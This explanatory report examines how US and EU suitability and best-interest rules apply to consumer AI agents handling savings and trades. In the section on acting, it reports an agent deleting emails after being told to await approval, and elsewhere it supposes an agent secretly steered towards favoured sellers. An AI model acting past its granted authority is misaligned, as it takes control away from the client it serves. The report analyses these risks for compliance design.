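# Suitability and best-interest rules as design requirements for consumer AI agents

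## What it means to know a client and act in the client's interest

Suitability and best-interest rules in financial law require a firm to learn about a client before advising her or selling to her, and then to act on what it has learned. Regulators wrote these rules for human brokers and advisers, but companies now also offer consumer AI agents. An agent is software built on an AI model that can answer questions and also take steps for a client, such as comparing, buying, paying or trading. Applying the duties to such an agent means restating them as things a company must build and an auditor can inspect.

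A client with $30,000 in a savings account tells an agent to "put my savings to work". She doesn't name a product, an amount or a date. A share fund, a government bond and a savings account with a higher interest rate would all satisfy her request, and each would suit some clients. If she needs the money for a house deposit in eight months, a share fund could fall and not recover in time. If she owes $9,000 on a credit card at 24% interest, paying off the card is probably better than any investment the agent could find. If her job is insecure and the $30,000 is all she has, quick access may matter more to her than return.

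Facts like these make up the client profile, which a firm uses to judge its advice. *Regulation best interest* (eCFR), the US rule for brokers, lists the client's age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash, tolerance for risk and anything else she discloses. Her five words include none of these facts. A model can fill the gaps with guesses about the typical saver, but the firm owes its duty to this particular client.

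### The parties and the reason for the duty

A broker carries out trades for clients and may also recommend them. An investment adviser charges for advice and often manages the client's portfolio. An AI agent adds a developer, which trains the underlying model, and a deployer, which offers the agent to the client. One company can be both, and a deployer may itself be a registered broker or adviser. If the deployer is a registered adviser, US law already covers the software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies the adviser's full duty to automated "robo-advisers" in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019).

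The agent cannot owe the duty itself. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) notes that software has no legal personhood and no assets from which to pay a judgment, and so places the duty on developers and deployers. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) divides the duty according to what each company controls. A company that sets a system's training and optimisation must do so loyally, and a company that controls monitoring and revision must do so with care and in good faith. Lange's division is more useful to an auditor because the company that controls a decision usually also has the evidence about it.

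A client needs more protection than an ordinary contract gives because she typically knows less than the seller and cannot easily check the advice. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) gives the example of a patient who needs a doctor's expertise and, because she lacks it herself, is exposed to a doctor who misuses it. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two legal justifications for the protection. The more common one is that entrusting someone with power over her money makes the client vulnerable, so the law protects her. The other is economic. It would cost the client too much to write a contract that covers every contingency and then monitor whether the adviser keeps to it, so courts fill the gaps with the terms the parties would have reached in a full negotiation.

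The two accounts agree on most cases but differ on waivers. If the duty is a default term, the parties can normally agree to drop it. The SEC does not allow a client to waive an adviser's federal fiduciary duty, though the client and adviser may agree on a narrower service. This position fits better with the account based on vulnerability.

Checking is even harder when the adviser is an agent. Genasci Smith and her co-authors note that a client may never see the options an agent passed over or the reasoning behind its choice. Disclosing a conflict of interest helps only a client who has the time and skill to weigh it and can go elsewhere.

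### Four standards, from following orders to best interest

Financial law varies in how much knowledge about a client it requires. Four standards, from least to most strict, cover most cases.

The least demanding kind of service is carrying out orders, which EU law calls execution-only service. Article 25 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, as published by the EU securities regulator ESMA, allows a firm to carry out a client's order for a simple product without any test. The client must have taken the initiative, and the firm must have told her clearly that it will not assess whether the product is appropriate. An agent that is told "Put my savings to work" and picks the product itself is doing more than carrying out an order, so its service is not execution-only.

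When a firm sells a product without giving advice, the appropriateness test covers only whether the client has the knowledge and experience to understand the product's risks. ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II appropriateness and execution-only requirements* (2022) tell firms to leave the client's finances and objectives out of this assessment, and ESMA's *MiFID II supervisory briefing on appropriateness* (2019) confirms that the rules do not specifically require firms to assess them. If the product fails the test, the firm must warn the client, who may still be able to go ahead. Suppose the client with the house deposit has bought share funds for ten years. She would easily pass the test for another share fund, even though the money is for a house, because the test doesn't consider what the money is for.

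A suitability test would rule out the share fund. A firm that gives investment advice or manages a portfolio must also learn about the client's financial situation, ability to bear losses, objectives and risk tolerance, and must recommend only what fits them. Several products would still be suitable, and the test does not determine which of them she should get.

Suppose two money-market funds remain, with near-identical holdings. One charges 0.1% a year. The other charges 0.6% and pays the deployer a commission. Both are suitable, but the higher fee would cost her about $150 more a year on $30,000. Under a best-interest duty, the deployer may not put its own interest ahead of hers, so it can choose the more expensive fund only for a reason related to her interests, not because of the commission.

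Ranking these standards as a ladder is a simplification, because ESMA describes even the appropriateness assessment as a way to act in the client's best interest, and the US and EU rules apply the standards to different services.

Fiduciary duty is the general duty of loyalty and care that investment advisers owe their clients, and that trustees, lawyers, doctors and company directors also owe. The SEC interprets an adviser's obligation to act in the client's best interest as covering both care and loyalty, and it places the duty to give suitable advice under care. The adviser's duty lasts throughout the relationship, whereas a broker's duty under Regulation Best Interest applies when the broker makes a recommendation.

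Fiduciary duty also differs from ordinary liability in that a breach need not cause a loss. Lange gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a platform that secretly instructs its shopping agent to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. The client gets her goods, but not the full benefit of an agent acting for her. An auditor who looked only for losing trades would miss both cases.

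### Two meanings of "know your customer"

The phrase "know your customer" is used for two different jobs. One is learning what a firm needs to know to serve a customer. *2090. Know Your Customer*, a rule from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, requires a firm to use reasonable diligence to know and retain the essential facts about every customer. The firm needs these facts to service the account, follow any special handling instructions, understand the authority of each person acting for the customer, and comply with the law.

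The other job is checking identity, to combat money laundering and terrorist finance. The SEC's *Customer Identification Programs For Broker-Dealers*, a joint rule with the Treasury, requires brokers to have reasonable procedures for verifying who is opening an account. The eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires US banks to include the same kind of check in their anti-money-laundering programme. A deployer can verify a client's identity perfectly and still not know that the client is about to buy a house. Below, "know your customer" always means the first job.

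### From answering to acting

A chatbot responds to each prompt with text. According to Genasci Smith and her co-authors, an agent runs on the same kind of language model but can also carry out multi-step tasks, call outside tools, query databases, keep information between sessions and work with other agents. A chatbot asked about the $30,000 can explain what a money-market fund is, while an agent with the right permissions can open the account and move the money. The client can check a chatbot's answer before she acts on it, but she may not learn of an agent's bad transfer until the money has gone.

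Agents differ in how much they do alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. As an operator, our client makes the plan and gives the agent particular tasks, such as comparing interest rates. As a collaborator, she plans with the agent. As a consultant, she answers questions about her preferences while the agent leads. As an approver, she confirms orders the agent has prepared, and as an observer, she reads afterwards what it bought.

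Feng and his co-authors treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same distinction, defining autonomy as how far an agent acts without the user and capability as how well it performs on tests. A weak model can therefore be given unrestricted access to a bank account, while a very capable one may need approval to act. The more autonomy an agent has, the less chance the client has to catch a mistake. Even a client who approves each order sees only that order, not the alternatives the agent rejected, so her approval is poor evidence that the order suits her.

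An agent also does not always stay at the level its user has chosen. Genasci Smith and her co-authors report that a security researcher at Meta said in February 2026 that her agent had deleted emails after she told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. This is a single anecdote about email, but it gives a deployer reason not to rely on a written instruction alone to keep an agent from making a proposed payment without approval.

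### The 2023 procedure for fiduciary design

Lawyers and computer scientists began translating these duties into design before agents of this kind were common. In 2023, Benthall and Shekman set out a procedure for designing an AI system that upholds its operator's fiduciary duties, or for auditing an existing one. The procedure consists of questions in six steps, and the answers to early questions shape the later ones.

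The designer starts with the sector and its purposes, roles and rules. Nobody is a fiduciary in all circumstances, and an agent that manages savings has a different job from one that books travel. The designer then identifies the principals, the people whose interests the system must serve. For our request, the principal is the client, not the deployer's fund partners.

Assessment of the principals' interests is the hardest step. One approach is to infer what a person values from her behaviour, using the standard equation for decisions over time:

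V(s) = maxₐ { r(s, a) + β E[V(s′) | s, a] }

Here V(s) is the value of being in situation s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward from taking action a, and E[V(s′) | s, a] is the expected value of the situation that follows. The factor β, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. If β is 0.80 a year, $100 in ten years is worth about $11 to the client today, compared with about $60 if β is 0.95.

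Benthall and Shekman acknowledge that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, that people act against their own interests, and that someone may want a fiduciary precisely because she handles money badly. They suggest that a system might learn a client's rewards at one level of patience and then advise her as if she were more patient. This might well help a saver who keeps withdrawing from her pension early, but it also lets the designer decide how patient she ought to be, which is hard to reconcile with the SEC's view that an adviser must adopt the client's own goals. A legal standard can make the client's interest easier to determine. For trusts, the prudent investor rule equates the beneficiary's interest with sound investing under modern portfolio theory, but it ignores what is unusual about her.

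Aggregation matters when there are several principals, such as a couple with a joint account who disagree about risk. Loyalty then requires the system to serve the interests it has assessed. Benthall and Shekman prefer a best-interests model of loyalty to one of obedience, because instructions to a complex system are never complete and the system's own design can influence which instructions a person gives. The last step, care, requires prudence and adequate information. It also covers inductive bias, the assumptions a system falls back on when it has little data about a case. A five-word request from a new client gives the agent little data, so unless it asks her questions, these assumptions will largely determine the decision.

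The technical parts of the procedure are dated because they largely assume a designer who trains a system on a reward function. Deployers today often build on another company's general-purpose model, and the questions about context, principals and interests remain more useful to them than the training methods. Later work has turned to the conduct of companies. Lange asks for audit trails that record the basis of decisions affecting users, and Genasci Smith and her co-authors want disclosure of commercial ties and the client's consent before certain high-stakes actions. Benthall and Shekman wrote that where the law is unsettled, a rubric like theirs is "necessary at best, and never sufficient" for compliance.

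### The form of an auditable obligation

One question in the 2023 procedure is "Is the system aligned with the principals' interests?", which no auditor could answer with a yes or a no. Courts have long had the same problem with the duties of loyalty and care. Benthall and Shekman explain that courts break these broad duties into subsidiary ones for each field, such as keeping books and records, which are easier to obey and enforce.

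An auditable obligation goes a step further by specifying who must act, what they must do and when, what record proves they did it, and what counts as failure. The table gives two examples. The first is the suitability statement that Article 25 of MiFID II already requires, with the failure condition inferred from the duty. The second is an illustration for the savings request.

| Part | Suitability statement | Savings request |
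|---|---|---|
| Who | The investment firm | The deployer |
| What | Give the client a statement of the advice and of how it meets her preferences, objectives and other characteristics | Find out when the client will need the money |
| When | Before the transaction, with a narrow exception for sales at a distance | Before the agent proposes or places a first investment |
| Record | The statement itself, in a durable medium | A dated entry in the client profile with the question and her answer |
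| Failure | A transaction without a timely statement, or a statement that does not connect the advice to the client | An investment with no such entry, or with an entry dated after it |

The duty always falls on a company or a person, never on the agent. A breach does not depend on whether the client lost money, so an auditor can find one even in a rising market.

Some duties cannot be fully reduced to a checklist. Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker must have a "reasonable basis to believe" that a recommendation is in the client's best interest, and a log cannot record a belief directly. A deployer can record the profile the agent used, the options it compared and the costs of each, and an auditor can check that all of these existed before the order went out. Deciding whether they amounted to a reasonable basis still requires judgement. A deployer could have every entry in place and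 still put the house deposit in the wrong fund, so the open-ended duties of loyalty and care have to stay in force alongside the checklist.

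## What the US rules require of a broker or adviser

A broker must follow FINRA's conduct rules, and also the SEC's Regulation Best Interest when it recommends an investment to a consumer. An investment adviser owes a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Many firms are both, so a deployer may owe a broker's duty when its agent suggests a fund and an adviser's duty when the agent manages the portfolio afterwards.

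Rule 2090, FINRA's know-your-customer rule, applies when a broker opens an account and for as long as it maintains the account. JD Supra's *SEC Approves Consolidated Know-Your-Customer* notes that the duty does not depend on a recommendation, so it also binds a broker whose agent only carries out orders. The broker must understand the authority of each person acting for the client. The rule mentions only persons, but if a client lets another company's agent into her brokerage account, the broker has good reason to find out what she has authorised it to do. Rule 2090 does not require the broker to judge whether an investment is good for the client.

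### Suitability under Rule 2111

FINRA's *2111. Suitability* applies when a broker recommends a security or an investment strategy. The broker must have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation suits the client, given the client's profile. That profile contains the nine facts listed in Regulation Best Interest, such as age and risk tolerance, plus anything else the client discloses.

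The broker must use reasonable diligence to obtain all nine facts. It may leave one out only if it has a reasonable basis, "documented with specificity", to think the fact irrelevant. This obligation is already close to auditable. Each of the nine fields in an agent's customer profile should hold an answer, a record of attempts to get one, or a written reason for not asking.

FINRA divides suitability into three obligations. Reasonable-basis suitability requires the broker to understand a product's potential risks and rewards and reasonably believe that it suits at least some investors. A broker that recommends a product it does not understand breaks the rule even if the product does well. Customer-specific suitability requires the recommendation to suit the particular client, which rules out a share fund for the house deposit. Quantitative suitability requires that a series of trades not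 be excessive when taken together. If an agent moved her money to a different bond fund every week, each fund might suit her while the switching charges reduced her savings. FINRA sets no numerical limit, but it names the turnover rate, which measures how often an account's holdings change, as one possible sign of excessive trading.

The broker also may not recommend that a customer keep buying an investment, such as $1,000 of a fund every month, without a reasonable basis to believe that she can afford it. The broker cannot disclaim its responsibilities under the rule, so a line in an agent's terms of use would not release the broker from them.

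Since June 30, 2020, Rule 2111 has not applied to any recommendation that falls under Regulation Best Interest. The SEC's regulation protects a natural person who uses a recommendation mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Rule 2111 still covers recommendations to companies, charities, pension funds and people who invest for a business. An institution can waive the customer-specific part of Rule 2111 by confirming that it exercises its own judgement, provided the broker reasonably believes the institution can evaluate the risks. Regulation Best Interest has no such exemption for consumers, and K&L Gates' *SEC Adopts A New Best Interest Standard of Conduct* notes that it covers even people of high net worth. Regulation Best Interest will therefore nearly always apply when a broker's consumer agent recommends a security.

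### The four obligations of Regulation Best Interest

Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to act in the client's best interest when making a recommendation, without placing the broker's own interest ahead of the client's. The broker fulfils this general duty by meeting four obligations, which cover disclosure, care, conflicts of interest and compliance. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *SEC Adopts Regulation Best Interest* (2019) stresses that these obligations are mandatory and not a safe harbour (an optional set of steps that protects a firm that follows them). The firm owes all four, while the individuals who work for it owe only disclosure and care.

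Under the disclosure obligation, the broker must tell the client in writing, before or at the time of the recommendation, that it is acting as a broker, what fees and costs she will pay, what services it offers, and what conflicts of interest come with the recommendation. The broker must also disclose important limits on what it can recommend. If an agent can choose from only twelve funds, all run by the deployer, the client should know that before she reads its suggestion. The SEC's 2019 adopting release makes clear that disclosure alone cannot satisfy the regulation.

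The conflict obligation requires a firm to have written policies for identifying every conflict tied to a recommendation and disclosing or eliminating it. For some conflicts, disclosure is not enough. The firm must mitigate incentives that could lead its people to put their own interests or the firm's ahead of the client's. It must also prevent a limited product menu from leading to recommendations that favor the firm over the client. It must eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses based on sales of particular securities within a limited period.

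The duty to mitigate is a poor fit for AI agents because it covers incentives for a "natural person" who works for the broker, which an agent is not. If a firm programs its agent to rank funds by the commission they pay, it may have no employee whose incentive it must mitigate. The general duty and the care obligation would still forbid the firm to put its commission first, and the staff who design the ranking may have incentives of their own. Even so, a rule written for agents would have to cover the ranking itself. The SEC proposed conflict rules for predictive technology in 2023 but withdrew them in 2025.

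The compliance obligation requires written policies reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the whole regulation. For an AI agent, those policies would presumably have to cover changes to the model and its instructions as well as staff training.

The care obligation has three parts, which follow the structure of Rule 2111 but set a stricter standard:

- **The product.** The broker must understand its potential risks, rewards and costs, and reasonably believe that it could be in the best interest of at least some consumers.
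- **The client.** The broker must reasonably believe that the recommendation is in this client's best interest, given her profile, and does not place the broker's interest ahead of hers.
- **The series.** The broker must reasonably believe that a series of recommended trades is not excessive and is in her best interest when taken together.

The word "costs" is new. FINRA's description of reasonable-basis suitability mentions only risks and rewards. The SEC discussed cost in the release accompanying its proposed rule, and National Law Review's *Best Interest Standard of Care for Advisors #9* describes how the agency then moved the word into the rule itself.

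### Two index funds

Suppose two funds track the same index of US shares. One charges 0.05% a year and the other 0.75%, so a client with $10,000 pays either $5 or $75. If she is investing for retirement in 20 years and can tolerate the risk, both may be suitable, because they hold the same shares. Arnold & Porter's *The SEC's Regulation Best Interest* (2019) notes that under some cases and guidance, suitability also required recommendations to be consistent with the client's best interests, but the SEC meant its own rule to go further.

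Regulation Best Interest requires the broker to consider the $70 difference. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* of April 2023, which gives the staff's views and has no legal force, advises firms to consider all the costs a client could bear and their likely effect over her time horizon. If both funds earn 6% a year before fees, her $10,000 grows in 20 years to about $31,800 in the cheaper fund and $27,800 in the other. The broker would have trouble justifying the more expensive fund, since it holds the same shares and leaves her nearly $4,000 poorer.

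The staff also expect the broker to compare reasonably available alternatives before it chooses a product. Comparing different share classes of one fund would probably not be enough. The broker should start with the range of investments that could meet the client's objectives and then narrow it to fit her profile. A firm with a very large catalogue does not have to evaluate everything in it, because its professionals may struggle to know every product. That reason is weaker for an agent, which can compare thousands of funds in seconds. A regulator might therefore expect a broader comparison from software, though the bulletin discusses only firms and their human professionals.

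The staff say firms must "always consider cost" but cannot meet the duty simply by picking the lowest-cost option. A broker does not always have to recommend the cheapest product. For example, a share fund charging 0.05% is cheaper than a money-market fund charging 0.1%, but it is the wrong place for a house deposit that the client needs in eight months.

Even between the two index funds, the more expensive one can be the better choice for a while. Suppose the client already owns it and would pay a 2% exit charge, or $200, if she sold within the next year. Switching now would cost her $200 and save her about $70 in fees. If she waits twelve months, she pays the extra $70 but can then sell without the charge. An agent that always moved clients to the fund with the lowest fee would leave her about $130 worse off.

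A deployer might sell only the 0.75% fund. The staff say that the best product on a limited menu may still not be in a client's best interest, and that the firm should then recommend none of its products. A deployer therefore has to build an agent that can answer "nothing we offer is right for you", and an auditor can test whether it ever does.

### What Regulation Best Interest leaves out

The regulation applies only when a broker makes a recommendation. If the client orders the 0.75% fund and the broker has not suggested it, the broker owes her no best-interest duty on that order. FINRA does not define "recommendation" and instead judges each case by its facts and circumstances, which makes the term hard to apply to an agent's output.

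The regulation also covers only securities. Advice to pay off a credit card or move cash to a better savings account generally falls outside it, even when that is the best advice. Debt still matters when the broker recommends a security, because the SEC staff include assets and debts in the client's profile. A client who owes $9,000 at 24% pays about $2,160 a year in interest. A broker who knew this would have trouble explaining why she should buy a share fund before paying off the debt.

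After the recommendation, the broker has no duty to monitor the account unless it has agreed to. If it has, the SEC's position in the adopting release is that a decision to leave the account alone is an implicit recommendation to hold. If a deployer promises a monthly review by its agent, and one month the agent finds nothing to change and sends the client no message, the deployer has still made a recommendation and needs a reasonable basis for it. An auditor would therefore want a record of the months in which the agent did nothing, as well as of its trades.

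The regulation also does not give clients a new right to sue a broker that breaks it. They have to rely on regulators or on other legal claims, such as negligence.

### The investment adviser's fiduciary duty

An adviser's duty covers the entire relationship and every client, including institutions. The adviser must give suitable advice and monitor the client's investments throughout the relationship. If the adviser chooses the brokers that carry out the client's trades, it must also seek best execution. Stradley Ronon's *Risk and Reward* (2019) describes Regulation Best Interest as similar to this duty in key elements but not a fiduciary standard.

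For a single recommendation, the two standards differ little. The SEC staff think they "generally yield substantially similar results", and an adviser would find the 0.75% fund as hard to justify as a broker would. The SEC has settled cases with advisers that failed to consider cheaper money-market funds while they or their affiliates shared in the revenue from more expensive ones.

Advisers and brokers have different duties after they make a recommendation. Suppose an agent helps a client invest $30,000 in January, and she loses her job in June. An adviser must generally update her profile so it can adjust its advice. A broker that made one recommendation in January, and did not agree to monitor the account, has no duty to revisit that recommendation when she loses her job. It must still try to update her account information periodically, and before any new recommendation it should generally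 update her profile if it has reason to believe something has changed. An agent that watches her account every day looks much more like an adviser than like a broker who calls twice a year.

How a firm earns its money also affects which conflicts an auditor should look for. A broker typically earns a commission on each trade, so it gains when clients trade more. An adviser often charges a percentage of the assets it manages, so it gains when clients invest more. A deployer that charges no commissions can therefore still have a financial reason to discourage a client from withdrawing money to pay off debt. At 1% a year, an adviser managing the full $30,000 would lose $90 in annual fees if the client withdrew $9,000 to pay off her card.

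To determine which duty applies when a firm is registered as both broker and adviser, the SEC looks at the type of account, how the firm describes it, how the firm charges and how clearly it told the client its role. Labelling the agent as one or the other is not enough to settle the question, and SEC staff warn that even disclosing the role may not settle it if the facts suggest otherwise.

### The rules in 2026

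The SEC has not amended Regulation Best Interest since adopting it in 2019, according to the eCFR text current to August 12, 2026. The SEC's staff have added no new answers on the rule since 2020 and have published bulletins instead, according to FINRA's *Reg BI Frequently Asked Questions*. FINRA has been revising its rulebook, but the changes described in Free Writings & Perspectives' *FINRA Forward* (2026) include new margin standards and trade reporting, not a new suitability test.

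The changes most relevant to agents concern what brokers may tell the public. In February, FINRA filed a proposed amendment to Rule 2210, which governs communications (SEC, *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change*, 2026). The SEC has since approved it, and *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* (Almazora, 2026) reports that brokers will soon be able to share targeted returns. On July 9, FINRA sought comments on a broader revision of the same rule, which Holland & Knight (2026) link partly to the growth of generative AI. A broker's agent may soon be able to show a client the return a fund aims for. The broker will still need a reasonable basis to believe the fund is right for the client, and an attractive target could make the client less likely to question the choice.

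CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses SEC's 2026 Rulemaking Agenda* (2026) lists an SEC proposal to let advisers charge performance fees to more kinds of client. An adviser that takes a share of the gains but bears none of the losses has an incentive to take more risk, and a deployer could build that incentive into an agent's settings.

### Which words a program can check

Some of the wording in these rules is precise enough for software to test, but other words, especially "reasonable" and "best interest", require a judgement about a particular client. Most requirements contain both kinds of wording.

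| Requirement | What a program can check | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Written disclosure "prior to or at the time of" the recommendation | Whether a dated disclosure exists and came in time | Whether it is "full and fair" and covers every "material" fact |
| Client profile | Whether each field has an answer or a documented reason for leaving it out | Whether the facts are sufficient for this product |
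| Risks, rewards and costs | Whether the agent used the correct fees and exit charges | Whether a benefit justifies a higher cost |
| Series of trades | The number of trades and their total cost | Whether they are "excessive" for this client |
| Ban on sales contests and quotas | Whether payment records show rewards for selling particular securities | Whether an unusual reward counts as a contest or quota |
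| "Reasonable basis to believe" | Whether the agent compared alternatives before it chose | Whether the comparison supports the choice |
| "Best interest" | Whether the choice breaks a fixed limit, such as the date when she needs the money | Whether the choice serves her interests overall |

A program is better at finding breaches than at proving compliance. It can detect that a required disclosure is missing, which means the broker has broken the rule, but if the disclosure is there, someone still has to read it to check whether it complies.

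The existing rules also do not require firms to document their comparison of alternatives, which leaves auditors short of important evidence. The SEC staff warn that firms may struggle to show compliance without this record. A human broker might reasonably object to the paperwork, but an agent can save the list of funds it compared with almost no extra work, so a design standard for agents could require it to do so.

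### The dispute over leaving "best interest" undefined

According to Paul Hastings, the SEC chose not to define "best interest" in the rule text, and in its release the SEC describes compliance as "principles-based". Whether a broker has met the duty depends on an objective assessment of the facts at the time of the recommendation. A broker can therefore breach the duty while acting sincerely, and a later loss does not prove a breach.

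The argument for this approach is that any short definition would sometimes give the wrong answer. Following "the lowest fee" would have cost the client $130 in the exit charge example, and following "the highest expected return" would mean investing her house deposit in shares. Firms could also design products that meet the definition without serving the client. This danger is greater with AI agents, because a developer can train a model to maximise whatever number stands in for the client's best interest, even when it is a poor guide.

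Critics answer that leaving the term open lets a broker defend almost any choice. According to the adopting release, a majority of the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee asked in November 2018 for a clearer duty, under which a firm would have to recommend the reasonably available options it reasonably believed were best for the investor. The committee also wanted the SEC to call the duty fiduciary. The SEC did neither in the rule text.

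The SEC also chose not to use stronger wording on conflicts. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, uses the phrase "without regard to" the firm's interests. According to a summary by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, the SEC instead kept "without placing" the firm's interest "ahead of" the client's. A broker may therefore have a stake in the outcome as long as that stake does not come first. If the broker can give some other reason for recommending the 0.75% fund, an outsider will struggle to prove that the broker's stake came first.

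There is some evidence that firms still fall short on this point. ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* lists "inadequate consideration of cost and available alternatives" among the problems under the care obligation, more than five years after firms had to start complying. But this also shows that examiners can find violations without a definition. The list does not show how many violations they miss, or whether stricter wording would have prevented the ones they found.

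The critics are right that the open term is hard to audit. The committee's version would still have required judgement, since it used the word "reasonably" twice, but it would have given auditors a more specific question, namely whether the firm had a better option for the client. A deployer can adopt that question without waiting for a change in the law by requiring its agent to record the strongest alternative it rejected and the reason, in terms of the client's circumstances. If the agent recommends keeping the 0.75% fund because of a $200 exit charge, an auditor can check the fund's terms to see whether the charge exists.

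## What the EU suitability and appropriateness tests require

In the EU, the service a firm provides determines whether it must apply the suitability test, the appropriateness test or neither. One agent could advise a client, sell to her without advice and carry out her orders in the same week.

Article 25 of MiFID II sets out the main duties. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* supplies the detail, mostly in a section headed *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*. ESMA has also published guidelines for firms and national supervisors on how to apply the law for each test.

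### The suitability test

Suppose the client with $30,000 and a house purchase in eight months lives in the EU and asks an investment firm's agent for advice. The firm needs three kinds of facts about her. Those about her knowledge and experience include the products she knows, the size and frequency of her past trades, and her education and profession. Her financial situation covers her regular income, assets and regular commitments, such as loan repayments. Her objectives include how long she wants to hold the investment, what it is for and how much risk she is willing to take.

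The firm must then have a reasonable basis for concluding that the specific transaction meets the client's objectives, that she can bear the risk financially, and that she knows enough to understand it. A transaction that fails any of these tests is unsuitable.

Willingness to take risk and ability to bear losses are separate. Our client might say that she could live with a 30% fall, but that would reduce her $30,000 to $21,000, which is too little if the seller of the house wants a $28,000 deposit. An agent that combined willingness and ability into a single "risk score" could hide this conflict, so the client profile needs a field for each.

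If the firm does not obtain the information the test requires, it must not recommend anything. FINRA's suitability rule is looser because it lets a broker omit a fact if the broker has a documented reason to think it irrelevant. An EU firm also has some discretion, since it decides how much information its service requires, but the agent has to stop if a necessary fact is missing. A language model can easily write a plausible recommendation without that fact, so a deployer would do better to enforce this in ordinary software outside the model.

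A firm may rely on what the client tells it unless it knows, or ought to know, that the information is manifestly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. A firm that uses an agent could be expected to know more than one that uses a human adviser. If the client has let the agent read her bank account and it shows $180 a month in card interest, the firm could hardly rely on her statement that she has no debts. The firm also must not discourage her from giving information, which should rule out a sign-up screen that urges her to skip the questions about income.

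*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1253* (2021) has also required firms to ask about clients' sustainability preferences since 2022. If no product meets a client's preferences and she decides to change them, the firm must record her decision and her reasons. When the client is dealing with an AI agent, the record should include the conversation that led to the change, because the agent may have persuaded her to make it.

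### Choosing and switching products

The firm must understand the products it selects and assess whether an equivalent product could meet the client's profile, taking cost and complexity into account. This resembles the comparison of alternatives that SEC staff expect under Regulation Best Interest. If none of its products is suitable, the firm may not recommend or trade in any of them for that client. SEC staff take a similar view, but in the EU this is a binding rule.

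When advice involves selling one investment to buy another, the firm must gather information about both and analyse the costs and benefits of the switch. It must be able to show that the benefits outweigh the costs, and an adviser must tell the client whether they do.

Take again the client with $10,000 in the 0.75% index fund, who would pay $200 to leave it for the 0.05% fund within the next twelve months. With the same 6% annual growth before fees, her choices over 20 years look like this:

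| Choice | Value after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Stay in the expensive fund | about $27,800 |
| Switch now and pay the charge | about $31,100 |
| Wait twelve months, then switch | about $31,600 |

Switching now passes the test because it leaves her about $3,300 better off than staying. Waiting is better still, but the rule on switching compares the benefits of a switch with its costs and does not cover switching later. The firm's general duty to act in her best interest should cover that option. A deployer could also require the agent to calculate the result of waiting whenever an exit charge is due to expire.

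### Reports before and after a trade

Before the transaction, an adviser must give the client a suitability statement explaining how the advice fits her investment term, knowledge and experience, attitude to risk and capacity for loss. The adviser must also state in it whether she is likely to need a periodic review.

In portfolio management, by contrast, the firm trades at its own discretion and explains in periodic reports how the investments meet the client's preferences and objectives. An agent that trades without asking will often be providing this service, and its client may not learn why a trade suited her until weeks later. The firm's internal record made at the time of the trade therefore matters more to an auditor than the periodic report.

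A firm that provides periodic suitability assessments must review its recommendations at least once a year, and more often for some clients and products, depending on the risk. A portfolio manager must have a written agreement that lists the types of instrument it may buy and sell, the types of transaction it may make, and anything the client has prohibited. These terms are part of the client's mandate (the authority she gives the agent), and a deployer can program them as limits on the agent's actions.

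### Responsibility for automated advice

The regulation covered automation well before today's agents existed. A firm that gives advice or manages a portfolio wholly or partly through an automated system is responsible for the suitability assessment, and that responsibility "shall not be reduced by the use of an electronic system". The clause covers decisions to trade as well as recommendations, so it applies both to an agent that suggests a fund and to one that buys it.

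A firm that licenses its model from a developer therefore cannot escape the duty by blaming the developer, though it may have a claim under their contract. The clause names only the investment firm providing the service, so it does not make the developer responsible to the client. It also does not settle whether a technology company offering a general-purpose agent is providing an investment service.

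Article 25 requires a firm to ensure that the "natural persons" who advise clients on its behalf have the necessary knowledge and competence, but an AI agent is not a natural person. ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* narrow this gap by recommending that the staff who define the algorithms behind automated advice understand them and can review the resulting advice. Staff cannot trace a language model's advice to specific rules as they can with a decision tree, so they have to rely more on reviewing the advice itself.

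Under the guidelines, a firm that offers robo-advice should tell the client how much people are involved and whether she can speak to one. It should also explain how her answers affect the advice, and whether the advice is based only on the questionnaire or also on other information the firm holds about her.

Online questionnaires need particular care because there may be no adviser to notice that a client has misunderstood a question. ESMA asks firms to consider whether the questions are clear enough, whether the client can get examples or explanations, and whether she can reach a person while answering. The system should also deal with inconsistent answers, by asking her to reconsider them or flagging them for staff. Firms should not rely too heavily on her own rating of her knowledge. They learn more by asking her what could happen to a fund's value in a bad year than by asking whether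 she understands investment risk.

If a client asks for both "no risk" and "highest return", a conversational agent can do better than a fixed form by noticing the conflict and asking which matters more. But the wording of its questions may vary between clients, so the firm cannot rely on approving a single questionnaire. The firm has to check samples of real conversations or fix the wording of the most important questions.

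ESMA also expects firms to document how their algorithms work, test them, keep a record of changes and suspend the advice if an error is likely to make it unsuitable. For an agent built on a language model, a model update should count as such a change even if the deployer's instructions stay the same.

### The appropriateness test, step by step

Suppose the client asks, without seeking advice, to buy a complex bond whose repayment depends on a share index.

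1. The firm asks about her knowledge and experience of this type of product.
2. It decides whether she can understand the risks.
3. If it decides that she cannot, it warns her that the product is not appropriate for her. If she has told it too little, it warns her that it is unable to judge.
4. She may ask to go ahead despite the warning, and the firm decides whether to accept her request.

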